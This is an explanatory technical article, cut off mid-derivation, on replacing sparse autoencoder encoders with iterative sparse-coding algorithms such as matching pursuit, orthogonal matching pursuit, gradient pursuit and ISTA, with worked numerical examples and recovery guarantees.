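# Inference-time optimisation with trained sparse autoencoder dictionaries

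## What does an SAE encoder do, and what does it mean to replace it?

In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, researchers train a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. The SAE represents each state as a weighted sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Its decoder stores the directions, and its encoder computes in one quick step which of them to use for a given state and how strongly. Inference-time optimisation (ITO) keeps the decoder but replaces the encoder with an iterative algorithm that searches for a good combination of directions separately for each state. This takes more computation but can reproduce the original state more accurately.

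### Superposition

A language model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a vector of numbers, called an activation, which changes from layer to layer. An activation has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, two models that SAE researchers often use. Single entries are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. As Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a layer with $n$ dimensions encodes far more than $n$ concepts, each as a fixed direction, and only a few are active on any one input. At most $n$ directions can be mutually perpendicular, so some must overlap. Allowing a little overlap makes room for many more, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space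 grows exponentially with its dimension (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024, *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*). The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are active at once.

It does make the concepts harder to read back out. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, stress that a network can encode a concept linearly without anyone being able to recover it linearly. They take a million concepts with 100 active at a time. A nonlinear recovery method then needs about 920 dimensions, and a linear one about 20,000. A typical hidden size of 4,096 lies between the two. (The figures come from growth formulas with the constants set to one, so only their rough size means anything.)

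### The encoder and the decoder

Write $x$ for an activation with $n$ entries, and let the SAE have $m$ latents, with $m$ much larger than $n$. In the baseline design the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $z$ is the code, a list of $m$ latent activations, most of them zero. The columns of the dictionary $D$ are the atoms $d_1, \dots, d_m$, each of length one, and the $b$ terms are constant offsets. For latent $i$, the encoder takes the inner product of the centred activation with row $w_i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, adds an offset, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The row $w_i$ works as a detector for the atom $d_i$, though the two can point in different directions.

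Training minimises a sum of two terms over a large set of activations:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the L1 norm, which is the sum of the latent activations, encourages a sparse code. Researchers want to limit L0, the number of non-zero latents, but its gradient is zero wherever it is defined, so they use L1 as a proxy.

The substitution has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose there is only one atom, the input is exactly that atom with coefficient 1, and $\lambda = 1$. The loss is $(1 - z)^2 + z$, which is smallest at $z = 1/2$. Setting $z = 1$ would reconstruct the input perfectly with the same single latent, but the penalty halves the coefficient. In the same way, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty systematically underestimate their latents' activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure the effect with a ratio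 $\gamma$, defined so that dividing every reconstruction by $\gamma$ gives the smallest squared error. A value of 1 means no bias, and anything lower means shrinkage. They also found that scaling the activations back up does not fully repair an SAE, since the penalty may have distorted the learned directions too.

Several later designs avoid the L1 penalty or confine it. The main families are these:

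- ReLU SAEs follow the formulas above.
- TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest latents for each input and set the rest to zero, so they need no penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply the same limit to a whole batch, so one input may use more latents than another.
- JumpReLU SAEs set a latent to zero unless it clears a threshold, and leave it at full size if it does.
- Gated SAEs detect which latents are active in one step and estimate their sizes in another, with the L1 penalty on the detection step only. When the two steps share weights, the encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder.
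- Matryoshka SAEs change the loss instead of the encoder: the first few latents must reconstruct the input by themselves, then the first few hundred, and so on, which pushes general concepts towards the front of the list.

In all six the encoder multiplies the input by one matrix and then applies some form of cut-off.

### Two problems in one network

Lewis Smith, in a section of Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, argued for treating an SAE's encoder and decoder separately, even though they are matrices of matching shape and train together. An SAE solves two problems at once. Dictionary learning finds a good set of atoms for a whole body of data, and sparse approximation finds a code for one input using given atoms. A trained decoder is just a dictionary, so any sparse approximation algorithm can use it.

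With $b_{\text{dec}}$ already subtracted from $x$, the sparse approximation problem reads

$$\min_{z} \|x - Dz\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z\|_0 \le k, \quad z \ge 0.$$

*Matrix-wise $\ell_0$-constrained Sparse Nonnegative Least Squares* (2020) calls this k-sparse non-negative least squares. Classical sparse approximation lets coefficients take either sign, but SAE users normally treat a latent as absent or present to some degree, so the problem requires $z \ge 0$. This condition matters because, according to *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least $\ell_1$-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* (2013), mathematical results about the sparsest solution of a linear system do not carry over directly to the sparsest non-negative solution.

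Once the support (the set of non-zero latents) is known, finding the latents' values is a least-squares problem with a sign constraint, which computers solve quickly. Finding the support is the hard part. A brute-force search would try every choice of $k$ atoms, which is roughly $10^{120}$ choices for a dictionary of 16,384 atoms with 40 active. An essentially better exact method is unlikely to exist, because the problem is NP-hard. For a general dictionary, it is NP-hard even to approximate within any factor, as *Sparse Approximation is Provably Hard under Coherent Dictionaries* (2017) notes. Finding the best dictionary is also NP-hard, as *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (2014) proves.

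These are worst-case results, and good approximations exist. Matching pursuit and its variants build the support one atom at a time, while ISTA and FISTA use an L1 penalty instead of a limit on L0. None of them guarantees the best code for an arbitrary dictionary, so replacing an SAE's encoder with one of these methods means using a slower but usually better approximation.

### Why one linear map may give a poor code

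Suppose the dictionary is perfect and the activation really is a sparse sum of atoms with coefficients $z_j$. The natural way to score atom $i$ is to take its inner product with the activation. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, write out what that gives:

$$d_i^\top x = z_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (d_i^\top d_j)\, z_j.$$

The first term is the right answer. The sum is interference from every other active atom that overlaps with $d_i$.

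Suppose two atoms have an inner product of 0.6, and the input is the first atom with coefficient 10. The scores are 10 and 6. The second atom is absent and scores 6 only because it overlaps with the first. A threshold above 6 would remove this false score, but it would also miss the second atom when it is present alone with coefficient 5. An algorithm that works in steps can avoid this problem. It picks the first atom, subtracts its contribution from the input, and leaves the second atom at zero because nothing remains.

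Statisticians call this explaining away. In Vafaii and colleagues' example, wet grass could be due to rain or to a sprinkler. A wet roof is evidence for rain, and once rain accounts for the grass, the sprinkler becomes less likely, even though the roof provides no direct evidence about sprinklers. They also prove that, for binary features with Gaussian noise, if an atom overlaps another without being parallel to it, no single projection of the input, followed by any scalar function, gives the exact probability that the atom is present. The result applies to ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, Gated SAEs with shared weights, and BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs that run with a fixed threshold. It does not apply to TopK, because whether one latent survives depends on the scores of all the others. However, the scores that TopK ranks still come from one linear map and contain the same interference.

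A trained encoder is better than this raw scoring because it can learn detectors that differ from the atoms. With only two atoms, making the second atom's detector perpendicular to the first atom would remove the false score. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) shows that SAEs do something like this. Their encoders offset the average interference through each detector's bias and length, and turn detectors away from atoms that often fire alongside their own. But the ideal detectors depend on which atoms are active, and an encoder uses the same detectors for every combination, so they can only be a compromise. In SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, Costa and Tolooshams measured the distance between the coefficients and the least-squares optimum for the atoms the encoder had selected. The distance shrank during training but never reached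 zero. This measurement doesn't check whether the encoder selected the right atoms, so the distance could be zero even with the wrong ones.

### The amortisation gap

An SAE encoder is a case of amortised inference: one function, trained once, serves all inputs and spares the user a separate optimisation for each. The loss in quality that comes with this is the amortisation gap. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, define it by means of an objective $Q(z; x, D) = \|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda R(z)$, where $R$ is some penalty on dense codes. For an encoder $f$ the gap is

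$$\Delta = Q\big(f(x); x, D\big) - \min_z Q(z; x, D).$$

The gap between the encoder's loss and the minimum possible loss is never negative, and it is zero only if the encoder returns an optimal code. When the minimum can't be computed, researchers substitute the loss reached by a good iterative solver, which can underestimate the gap but not overestimate it.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues use the term somewhat differently, to mean the difference in how well an encoder and a per-input solver recover the true code. The two meanings can lead to different conclusions, because a solver may reach a lower error with atoms that the network never used, which improves the objective but makes the code a worse explanation.

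O'Neill and colleagues proved that an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity must have a non-zero amortisation gap in the following setting. Codes with at most $k \ge 2$ non-zero entries out of $m$ pass through a linear map into $n < m$ dimensions, and a sparse-recovery algorithm can recover every code from the result.

In the smallest case, codes have three latents, at most two of them active, so they lie on the three coordinate planes. The decoder maps all three onto a single plane. The encoder's linear part can tilt and stretch that plane, but the result is still one plane, and setting negative values to zero does not correctly recover the original three. If three atoms lie 120 degrees apart in the plane and also serve as the detectors, an input of 10 times the first atom scores 10, −5 and −5, which ReLU turns into the correct code. An input of 10 times the first plus 10 times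 the second scores 5, 5 and −10, so both active latents come out at half their true size. A least-squares fit on the two active atoms would return 10 and 10. Other detectors could correct the pairs, but they would introduce errors elsewhere.

The theorem covers the worst case, because it requires exact recovery of every allowed code. O'Neill and colleagues contrast it with earlier results in which simple encoders succeed with high probability on codes drawn from a random distribution. The size of the gap on real activations has to be measured experimentally. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that the gap can be small on data like the training set and widen when concepts occur in new combinations.

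### How researchers measure codes and dictionaries

Sparsity is the simple part: L0, averaged over inputs. For reconstruction there are two common measures. Variance explained compares the error with the spread of the activations,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)},$$

so a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Loss recovered looks at the effect on the language model. Researchers put $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ while the model runs and record its average loss at predicting the next token, $L_{\text{SAE}}$. They compare it with the normal loss $L$ and with the loss $L_0$ that results when they replace the activation with zeros:

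$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_0 - L}.$$

Replacing GPT-2 XL's activations with reconstructions from one of Google DeepMind's SAEs raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while replacing them with zeros raised it above 10, so the SAE recovered about 97.5% of the loss. This percentage overstates the SAE's quality, because zeros raise the loss so much that almost any other replacement scores well. The team preferred to use the change in loss itself for deep models.

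In experiments with synthetic data, the true features are known, so researchers can compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They pair each learned feature with one true feature to maximise the total similarity, then average the similarity over the pairs. Some researchers compute MCC on the codes, using the correlation between a latent's activations and those of the true feature. Others compute it on the dictionary. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses the absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions and true directions. The difference matters a lot for ITO, because a new encoder can change the MCC of the codes but not the MCC of a fixed dictionary.

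Real language models come without a list of true features, so interpretability has to be tested indirectly. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse probing, which finds the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples of a known concept, such as sentiment, and trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. With $k = 1$, high accuracy means that one latent tracks the concept well. Automated interpretability scoring uses a language model as a judge. The judge is given text that activates a latent, writes a description, and uses it to predict which new passages will activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions or, in some studies, their F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses. Karvonen and colleagues remark that such scores often fail to distinguish between SAE designs.

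They also warn against trusting reconstruction alone. An infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could in theory reconstruct every input perfectly by keeping an atom for each, but it would explain nothing. This warning applies directly to ITO because its most immediate benefit is better reconstruction.

### Two ways to replace an encoder

Researchers can replace the encoder after training without changing the atoms, so any change in the results comes from the codes. Google DeepMind introduced ITO for SAEs mainly as a way to compare dictionaries. Using the same solver on two dictionaries means the comparison no longer depends on how good their encoders were. A solver that fits its coefficients by least squares also undoes shrinkage, so some of the improvement from replacing an encoder may not come from choosing better atoms.

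Alternatively, researchers can train the SAE with an iterative encoder from the start, as in the matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE). MP-SAE has no encoder weights. It selects latents one at a time by comparing the atoms with the part of the activation that remains unexplained. The atoms limit which codes are possible, and the codes shape the updates to the atoms, so training with a different encoder also produces a different dictionary.

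That carries a risk that swapping the encoder largely avoids. Anthropic's interpretability researchers chose SAEs over stronger dictionary-learning methods because they feared that a powerful algorithm would find features the network doesn't use. A network seems unlikely to run an iterative search to read its own activations. Google DeepMind took the concern seriously but thought it applied much less to ITO, because the dictionary still comes from an ordinary SAE. It left open whether the new codes would be as interpretable as the encoder's.

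## How do matching pursuit, orthogonal matching pursuit and gradient pursuit find a code?

All three algorithms are greedy. They start from an empty code and add one atom at a time, choosing the one that best matches the part of the activation still unexplained. They differ in how they update the coefficients after each choice. Matching pursuit (MP) changes only the chosen atom's coefficient. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) recalculates the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far. Gradient pursuit moves them all part of the way towards the values OMP would give.

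As before, $D$ is a fixed dictionary of unit-length atoms $d_i$, and $x$ is an activation minus the decoder's offset. The residual $r$ is $x$ minus the current reconstruction, and an atom's score is its inner product with the residual, $s_i = d_i^\top r$.

A small example in two dimensions shows how the algorithms behave. The dictionary has three atoms,

$$a = (1,\,0), \qquad b = (0.6,\,0.8), \qquad c = (0.8,\,0.6),$$

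and the input is $x = a + b = (1.6,\,0.8)$. The right code is therefore 1 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and 0 for $c$. Atom $c$ lies between the other two, and its inner product is 0.8 with $a$ and 0.96 with $b$.

### Matching pursuit

*Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries* (Mallat and Zhang, 1993) introduced matching pursuit to signal processing. Statisticians already had a version of it called projection pursuit regression.

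```
r = x,  z = 0
repeat until z has enough atoms or r is small enough:
    s = Dᵀ r                      (score every atom)
    i = the index with the largest |s[i]|
    z[i] = z[i] + s[i]
    r = r - s[i] d[i]
```

The atom with the largest absolute score is the one that reduces the error most by itself. Because $d_i$ has length one, subtracting $s_i d_i$ changes the squared error to

$$\|r - s_i d_i\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - 2s_i^2 + s_i^2 = \|r\|^2 - s_i^2.$$

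In the example, $a$ and $b$ both score 1.6 and $c$ scores 1.76. Matching pursuit picks $c$, the only atom not used to make $x$, because it overlaps with both $a$ and $b$. The residual becomes $x - 1.76c = (0.192,\,-0.256)$, with length 0.32. The scores are now 0.192 for $a$, −0.0896 for $b$ and 0 for $c$, so the second pick is $a$. The code after two steps is $1.76c + 0.192a$, and the residual is $(0,\,-0.256)$.

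That residual is perpendicular to $a$, the atom just chosen, but no longer to $c$. This happens in general. After a step on atom $i$, the new score of any atom $j$ is

$$d_j^\top (r - s_i d_i) = s_j - s_i\,(d_j^\top d_i).$$

The new score is zero for $j = i$. For an atom chosen one step earlier, $s_j$ was zero, so the new score is $-s_i\,(d_j^\top d_i)$, which is non-zero whenever the two atoms overlap. For $c$ it is $-0.192 \times 0.8 = -0.1536$. The negative score means $c$'s coefficient is now too large, because $a$ accounts for part of what $c$ was reconstructing.

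Matching pursuit can correct this only by choosing $c$ again. *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad, 1993) illustrates the problem with two overlapping atoms in a plane. The atoms can reconstruct any vector in the plane exactly, but matching pursuit keeps alternating between them, and each step removes only part of the remaining error. The error tends to zero but may still be large after any fixed number of steps.

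Matching pursuit can select an atom more than once, so an implementation has to add each new score, with its sign, to the atom's existing coefficient, as Blumensath and Davies do in *In Greedy Pursuit of New Directions*. The matching-pursuit pseudocode in Google DeepMind's post on ITO instead replaces the old coefficient with the absolute value of the new score. If the dictionary held only $a$ and $c$, the third step would return to $c$ with a score of −0.1536. The correct update would lower its coefficient from 1.76 to 1.6064, but the post's pseudocode would set it to 0.1536. Because it drops the score's sign, it would also push the residual in the wrong direction. The post also wrongly implies that matching pursuit, unlike gradient pursuit, never uses an atom twice. These errors don't affect the team's results, which came from gradient pursuit.

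### Orthogonal matching pursuit

OMP chooses atoms by the same rule as matching pursuit, but then refits the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far. Pati and colleagues proposed it as a repair to matching pursuit, although Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, traces the idea to at least 1989 and notes that many researchers found it independently. Below, $S$ is the set of chosen atoms, and $D_S$ and $z_S$ are the parts of the dictionary and the code for those atoms.

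```
r = x,  S = empty
repeat k times:
    s = Dᵀ r
    add to S the index with the largest |s[i]|
    z_S = the coefficients that minimise ‖x - D_S z_S‖²
    r = x - D_S z_S
```

The minimisation is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting its gradient to zero gives

$$D_S^\top D_S\, z_S = D_S^\top x, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad D_S^\top r = 0.$$

The second form means that the residual is perpendicular to every chosen atom, not only to the latest one. Chosen atoms therefore score zero from then on, so OMP never picks the same atom twice. After $k$ steps, it has the best reconstruction its $k$ atoms allow. If the dictionary spans the $n$-dimensional space, OMP reaches zero error after at most $n$ steps.

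In the example OMP also picks $c$ and then $a$. The equations for their coefficients are

$$z_c + 0.8\,z_a = 1.76, \qquad 0.8\,z_c + z_a = 1.6,$$

with the solution $z_c = 1.333$ and $z_a = 0.533$. The reconstruction $1.333c + 0.533a$ equals $x$ exactly.

Pati and colleagues calculate the refit recursively. They split the new atom into a part that the earlier atoms can reproduce and a remainder. Here $a = 0.8c + \gamma$, where the remainder $\gamma$ has squared length 0.36. Only $\gamma$ contributes anything new, so the coefficient of $a$ is the score of $a$ divided by 0.36, which is $0.192/0.36 = 0.533$. The rest of $a$ duplicates $c$, so $c$'s coefficient falls by $0.8 \times 0.533$, from 1.76 to 1.333. Matching pursuit's second step was too small because it held $c$ fixed, which gave $a$ a coefficient of only 0.192.

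OMP reconstructs the signal perfectly here but selects the wrong support, including $c$ and omitting $b$. If these atoms were SAE latents, variance explained would be 100%, but the explanation of the activation would still be wrong. Refitting corrects the coefficients but cannot exchange one atom for another.

### Gradient pursuit

An exact refit after every pick takes a lot of computation when the dictionary is large. *Gradient Pursuits* (Blumensath and Davies, 2008) replaces it with a single gradient descent step on the chosen coefficients.

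```
r = x,  z = 0,  S = empty
repeat:
    s = Dᵀ r
    add to S the index with the largest |s[i]|
    g = s for the atoms in S, and 0 for all others
    u = D g
    α = (u·r) / (u·u)
    z = z + α g
    r = r - α u
```

Computing $g$ takes almost no extra work. The gradient of $\tfrac12\|x - Dz\|^2$ with respect to the code $z$ is $-D^\top r$, so the scores already give the direction in which the error falls fastest. The algorithm only has to set the entries of unchosen atoms to zero.

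The step size $\alpha$ follows from a short calculation. Changing the code by $\alpha g$ changes the reconstruction by $\alpha D g = \alpha u$, so the squared error becomes

$$\|r - \alpha u\|^2 = r^\top r - 2\alpha\,u^\top r + \alpha^2\,u^\top u.$$

This is a parabola in $\alpha$. Its derivative, $-2\,u^\top r + 2\alpha\,u^\top u$, is zero at

$$\alpha = \frac{u^\top r}{u^\top u}.$$

The numerator also equals $g^\top g$, because $u^\top r = g^\top D^\top r$ and $g$ agrees with $D^\top r$ wherever $g$ is non-zero. The step size is therefore always positive, and it reduces the error as much as any step in that direction can.

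The first two steps of gradient pursuit are identical to those of matching pursuit for any dictionary. At the first step, $S$ contains only one atom, so $g$ has one non-zero entry, $u$ is that entry times an atom of length one, and $\alpha = 1$. The residual is then perpendicular to that atom, so the atom's entry in $g$ is zero at the second step and again only the new atom's coefficient changes. In the example, the code is $1.76c$ after the first step and $1.76c + 0.192a$ after the second, which leaves an error of 0.256.

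From the third step onwards, the older atoms generally have non-zero scores, and gradient pursuit corrects their coefficients along with the new atom's. In the example, the scores are now 0 for $a$, −0.2048 for $b$ and −0.1536 for $c$. The original algorithm ranks atoms by absolute score, so it would add $b$ with a negative coefficient, which an SAE's code does not allow.

### Keeping the coefficients non-negative

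Each algorithm needs a different change to satisfy $z \ge 0$.

The usual change to matching pursuit is to drop the absolute value and pick the atom with the largest positive score. MP-SAE, from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), uses this rule and adds up the contributions when it picks an atom more than once. The rule can only raise coefficients. In the example, no atom has a positive score after two steps, so the code stays at $1.76c + 0.192a$. A better code exists on the same two atoms, but reaching it would require lowering the coefficient of $c$.

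For OMP, the refit has to become a non-negative least-squares problem, because ordinary least squares can return negative values even when every atom had a positive score when it was chosen. If the chosen atoms were $b$ and $c$, for instance, ordinary least squares would give $2.857c - 1.143b$, which reconstructs $x$ perfectly but gives $b$ a negative activation. The best non-negative fit on those two atoms is $1.76c$, so $b$ drops out of the support.

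Google DeepMind adapted gradient pursuit by removing the absolute value from the selection and setting negative coefficients to zero after each step. Unlike the non-negative matching pursuit above, this version can lower a coefficient, because $g$ keeps the negative scores of atoms already in the support. At the third step in the example, the largest score is 0, for $a$, which is already in the support. The only non-zero entry of $g$ is −0.1536, for $c$, so the coefficient of $c$ falls to 1.606. The score of $a$ is then positive again, and later steps alternate between updating the two coefficients.

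| Step | Non-negative MP | Non-negative OMP | Non-negative gradient pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76c (error 0.320) | 1.76c (0.320) | 1.76c (0.320) |
| 2 | 1.76c + 0.192a (0.256) | 1.333c + 0.533a (0) | 1.76c + 0.192a (0.256) |
| 3 | no change | finished | 1.606c + 0.192a (0.205) |
| 4 | no change | finished | 1.606c + 0.315a (0.164) |
| 10 | no change | finished | 1.405c + 0.476a (0.043) |

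Gradient pursuit approaches OMP's answer, including OMP's wrong support. Its error shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at each step, and 0.8 is the overlap between $a$ and $c$. Blumensath and Davies (2009), in *Stagewise Weak Gradient Pursuits*, give the general bound for the unclipped algorithm. Take the squared error in excess of what an exact refit on the chosen atoms would leave. One gradient step leaves at most a fraction

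$$\left(\frac{\kappa - 1}{\kappa + 1}\right)^2$$

of it, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $D_S^\top D_S$, the table of inner products between the chosen atoms. For two atoms with overlap $\rho$ the fraction is $\rho^2$. With an overlap of 0.1, one step removes at least 99% of the excess. With an overlap of 0.8 it may remove only 36%, and the example is a case of exactly that.

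On random dictionaries, one gradient step per atom is usually enough for gradient pursuit. *In Greedy Pursuit of New Directions* (Blumensath and Davies) reports tests on 1,000 dictionaries of 256 random atoms in 128 dimensions, with each test signal built from 64 atoms. Gradient pursuit's error was between those of matching pursuit and OMP, and was close to OMP's over a wide range of sparsity levels. Random atoms seldom overlap much, though, so a trained dictionary with groups of similar atoms is a harder test.

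If one gradient step between picks is not enough, an implementation can take several. Blumensath and Davies also propose a better search direction that combines the current gradient with the previous direction, so that a new step does not undo the last one. They recommend this version in their 2009 paper because each step reduces the error at least as much as a plain gradient step and, with some rearrangement, requires no additional multiplications by the dictionary. In the example, it reaches $1.333c + 0.533a$ at the second step, as OMP does. Google DeepMind used the plain gradient.

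With clipping, the algorithm loses the guarantee that every step reduces the error, because the formula for $\alpha$ assumes that every coefficient is free to move and clipping stops some of them. Suppose two chosen atoms overlap by 0.9 and have scores of 0.1 and −0.1, and the second atom's coefficient is already close to zero. The two changes nearly cancel in the reconstruction, so the formula gives a large step, $\alpha = 10$, which would raise the first coefficient by 1 and lower the second by 1. Clipping blocks the second change, leaving a move of 1 along the first atom, where 0.1 would have been best, and the squared error rises by about 0.8. This happens only when atoms overlap strongly, and later steps can correct it.

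### Why gradient pursuit suits GPUs and TPUs

Fast implementations of OMP keep a factorisation of the chosen atoms and extend it with each new atom, rather than solving the least-squares problem from scratch at each step. This is typically a QR factorisation, which writes $D_S$ as a matrix with perpendicular columns times a triangular matrix. Standard software does this well on an ordinary processor, but language models run on GPUs and TPUs, which are fast because they do many multiplications at once. These chips are less suited to solving triangular systems, because each small calculation depends on the one before, and each input in a batch has a different set of atoms and so a different system.

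Gradient pursuit multiplies by the dictionary only twice per step, computing $D^\top r$ for the scores and $Dg$ for the step size. Matching pursuit needs only the first. These chips do such multiplications best, and can do them for a whole batch of activations at once. Google DeepMind stores $g$ as a full-length vector that is nearly all zeros, because the chips handle dense multiplication so much better than sparse indexing that the extra arithmetic doesn't matter. The team wanted to measure loss recovered by inserting the reconstructions into a running language model, and gradient pursuit let them do this without moving activations to another processor and back.

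Gradient pursuit needs two such multiplications for every atom in the code, while an SAE encoder needs only one in total, so gradient pursuit is still much slower than the encoder it replaces.

### What low overlap between atoms guarantees

OMP returns the wrong support in the example, but $x$ alone can't identify the right one, because $a + b$ and $1.333c + 0.533a$ are both exact, non-negative codes with two atoms. Any two atoms that aren't parallel span the whole plane, so in two dimensions a two-atom code is never unique without further restrictions. Non-negativity rules out the pair $b$ and $c$, but leaves the other two pairs.

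In larger spaces, uniqueness depends on the spark, the size of the smallest set of atoms in which one is a linear combination of the others. Every code with $m$ atoms is the only $m$-atom code for its input exactly when $m$ is less than half the spark. In the plane the spark is at most 3, so only one-atom codes qualify. In $n$ dimensions it can be as high as $n + 1$, so codes with up to $n/2$ atoms can qualify.

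The spark is hard to compute for a large dictionary, so researchers often use the coherence instead. It is the largest absolute inner product between any two different atoms:

$$\mu = \max_{i \ne j} |d_i^\top d_j|.$$

Tropp proved that if an input is an exact combination of $m$ atoms and

$$m < \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\mu} + 1\right),$$

then that code is the sparsest one, no other code is equally sparse, and OMP finds it in $m$ steps. The example has $\mu = 0.96$, and the right-hand side is 1.02, so the theorem covers only inputs made of a single atom. To cover two atoms, the coherence would have to be below 1/3.

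The reasoning behind the theorem also explains why the first pick went wrong. Atom $c$ is a combination of the two true atoms, $c = 0.35a + 0.75b$, and its score is the same combination of their scores:

$$0.35 \times 1.6 + 0.75 \times 1.6 = 1.1 \times 1.6 = 1.76.$$

The two weights add up to more than 1, so $c$ can outscore both true atoms. Tropp's exact recovery condition requires the absolute weights to sum to less than 1 for every atom outside the true support. (If an atom lies outside the span of the true atoms, the weights are those of its projection onto that span.) When the condition holds, no outside atom can outscore the best true atom at any step, because the residual stays within the span of the true atoms. OMP therefore adds a true atom at each step and never repeats one, so it finds all $m$ in $m$ steps. Low coherence is an easy way to ensure that the weights are small.

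For a dictionary of the size used in SAEs this guarantee is weak. However carefully one arranges $N$ atoms in $n$ dimensions, the coherence cannot fall below

$$\sqrt{\frac{N - n}{n\,(N - 1)}}.$$

For 16,384 atoms in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the lowest possible coherence is about 0.019, so even a perfectly arranged dictionary would have a guarantee for at most 26 active atoms. Trained dictionaries are far from this ideal, and a single pair of atoms with an overlap of 0.5 reduces the number to one. Tropp calls coherence a blunt instrument for this reason and offers a finer measure, the cumulative coherence $\mu_1(m)$, which is the largest total overlap between one atom and any $m$ others. OMP succeeds whenever $\mu_1(m-1) + \mu_1(m) < 1$. One pair with a large overlap affects this measure less when all other overlaps are small.

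Real activations are also not exact combinations of a few atoms. For that case, Tropp shows that if $\mu_1(m) \le 1/3$, OMP's error with $m$ atoms is at most $\sqrt{1 + 6m}$ times the smallest error possible with $m$ atoms. For ten atoms the factor is 7.8, which is too loose to be much use in judging the quality of an SAE reconstruction. These are worst-case results, and greedy algorithms usually do far better on typical inputs, but they cannot guarantee the quality of any particular code.

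The guarantees for ITO are strongest when a dictionary's atoms overlap little. Costa and colleagues point out that a one-step encoder also needs low overlap, because it keeps interference small, so replacing the encoder has least to offer for these dictionaries. An iterative algorithm is most useful where atoms overlap, but it is also less certain to succeed there. However, Costa and colleagues cite earlier work showing that matching pursuit can converge quickly and recover the active components of a highly coherent dictionary if the strong overlaps stay within small groups of atoms.

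Greedy algorithms can also fail when the right code is unique. We can see this by adding a third dimension to the example, keeping $a$, $b$ and $x$ in the original plane and tilting $c$ slightly out of it, to $(0.76,\,0.57,\,0.312)$. No atom is now a combination of the others, so $a + b$ is the only exact code. But $c$ still scores 1.672 against 1.6 for $a$ and $b$, so OMP still picks it first. It then picks $a$, so with a limit of two atoms it returns the wrong support, with an error of 0.384.

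OMP corrects this in a third step by adding $b$ and refitting all three atoms, which gives coefficients of 1 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and 0 for $c$. Non-negative matching pursuit can't correct it, because it stalls after two steps with an error of 0.544. In *Stagewise Weak Gradient Pursuits*, Blumensath and Davies found that selecting extra atoms helps more generally. They let OMP and related greedy algorithms choose twice as many atoms as they had used to build each signal, then discarded all but the largest coefficients. This recovered the true support somewhat more often than stopping at the correct number of atoms.

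Blumensath and Davies report that greedy algorithms typically do worse when the true coefficients are all of similar size, because then no true atom stands out. In the example, both coefficients equal 1. If the input were $3a + b$ instead, with the same three atoms in the original plane, $a$ would score 3.6 and $c$ only 3.36, so OMP would pick $a$, then $b$, and return the right code.

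## How do ISTA and FISTA find a code, and what does the L1 penalty do to it?

Pursuit algorithms build a code one atom at a time. ISTA (the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm) and its faster version FISTA instead adjust every latent at every step, while an L1 penalty pushes most of them to zero. For an activation $x$, with the decoder's offset already subtracted, and a fixed dictionary $D$, they minimise

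$$F(z) = \tfrac12\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \ge 0.$$

Statisticians call this problem the Lasso. Unlike the search for the best code with $k$ atoms, it is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The factor ½ only simplifies the derivative.

The L1 penalty treats atoms alike only if they have equal lengths. Evtimova and LeCun (2021) explain in *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* that doubling every atom and halving every latent leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the L1 norm. If a trained SAE has atoms of different lengths, the solver will favour the long ones unless the user first rescales them all to length one.

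### One step of ISTA

Write $r = x - Dz$ for the residual and $s = D^\top r$ for the atoms' scores, as before. The gradient of the squared-error term is $-s$. Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, derive the ISTA step by replacing that term, near the current code $z$, with a simpler function that is never smaller:

$$\tfrac12\|x - Dz'\|^2 \;\le\; \tfrac12\|x - Dz\|^2 - s^\top(z' - z) + \frac{1}{2\eta}\|z' - z\|^2.$$

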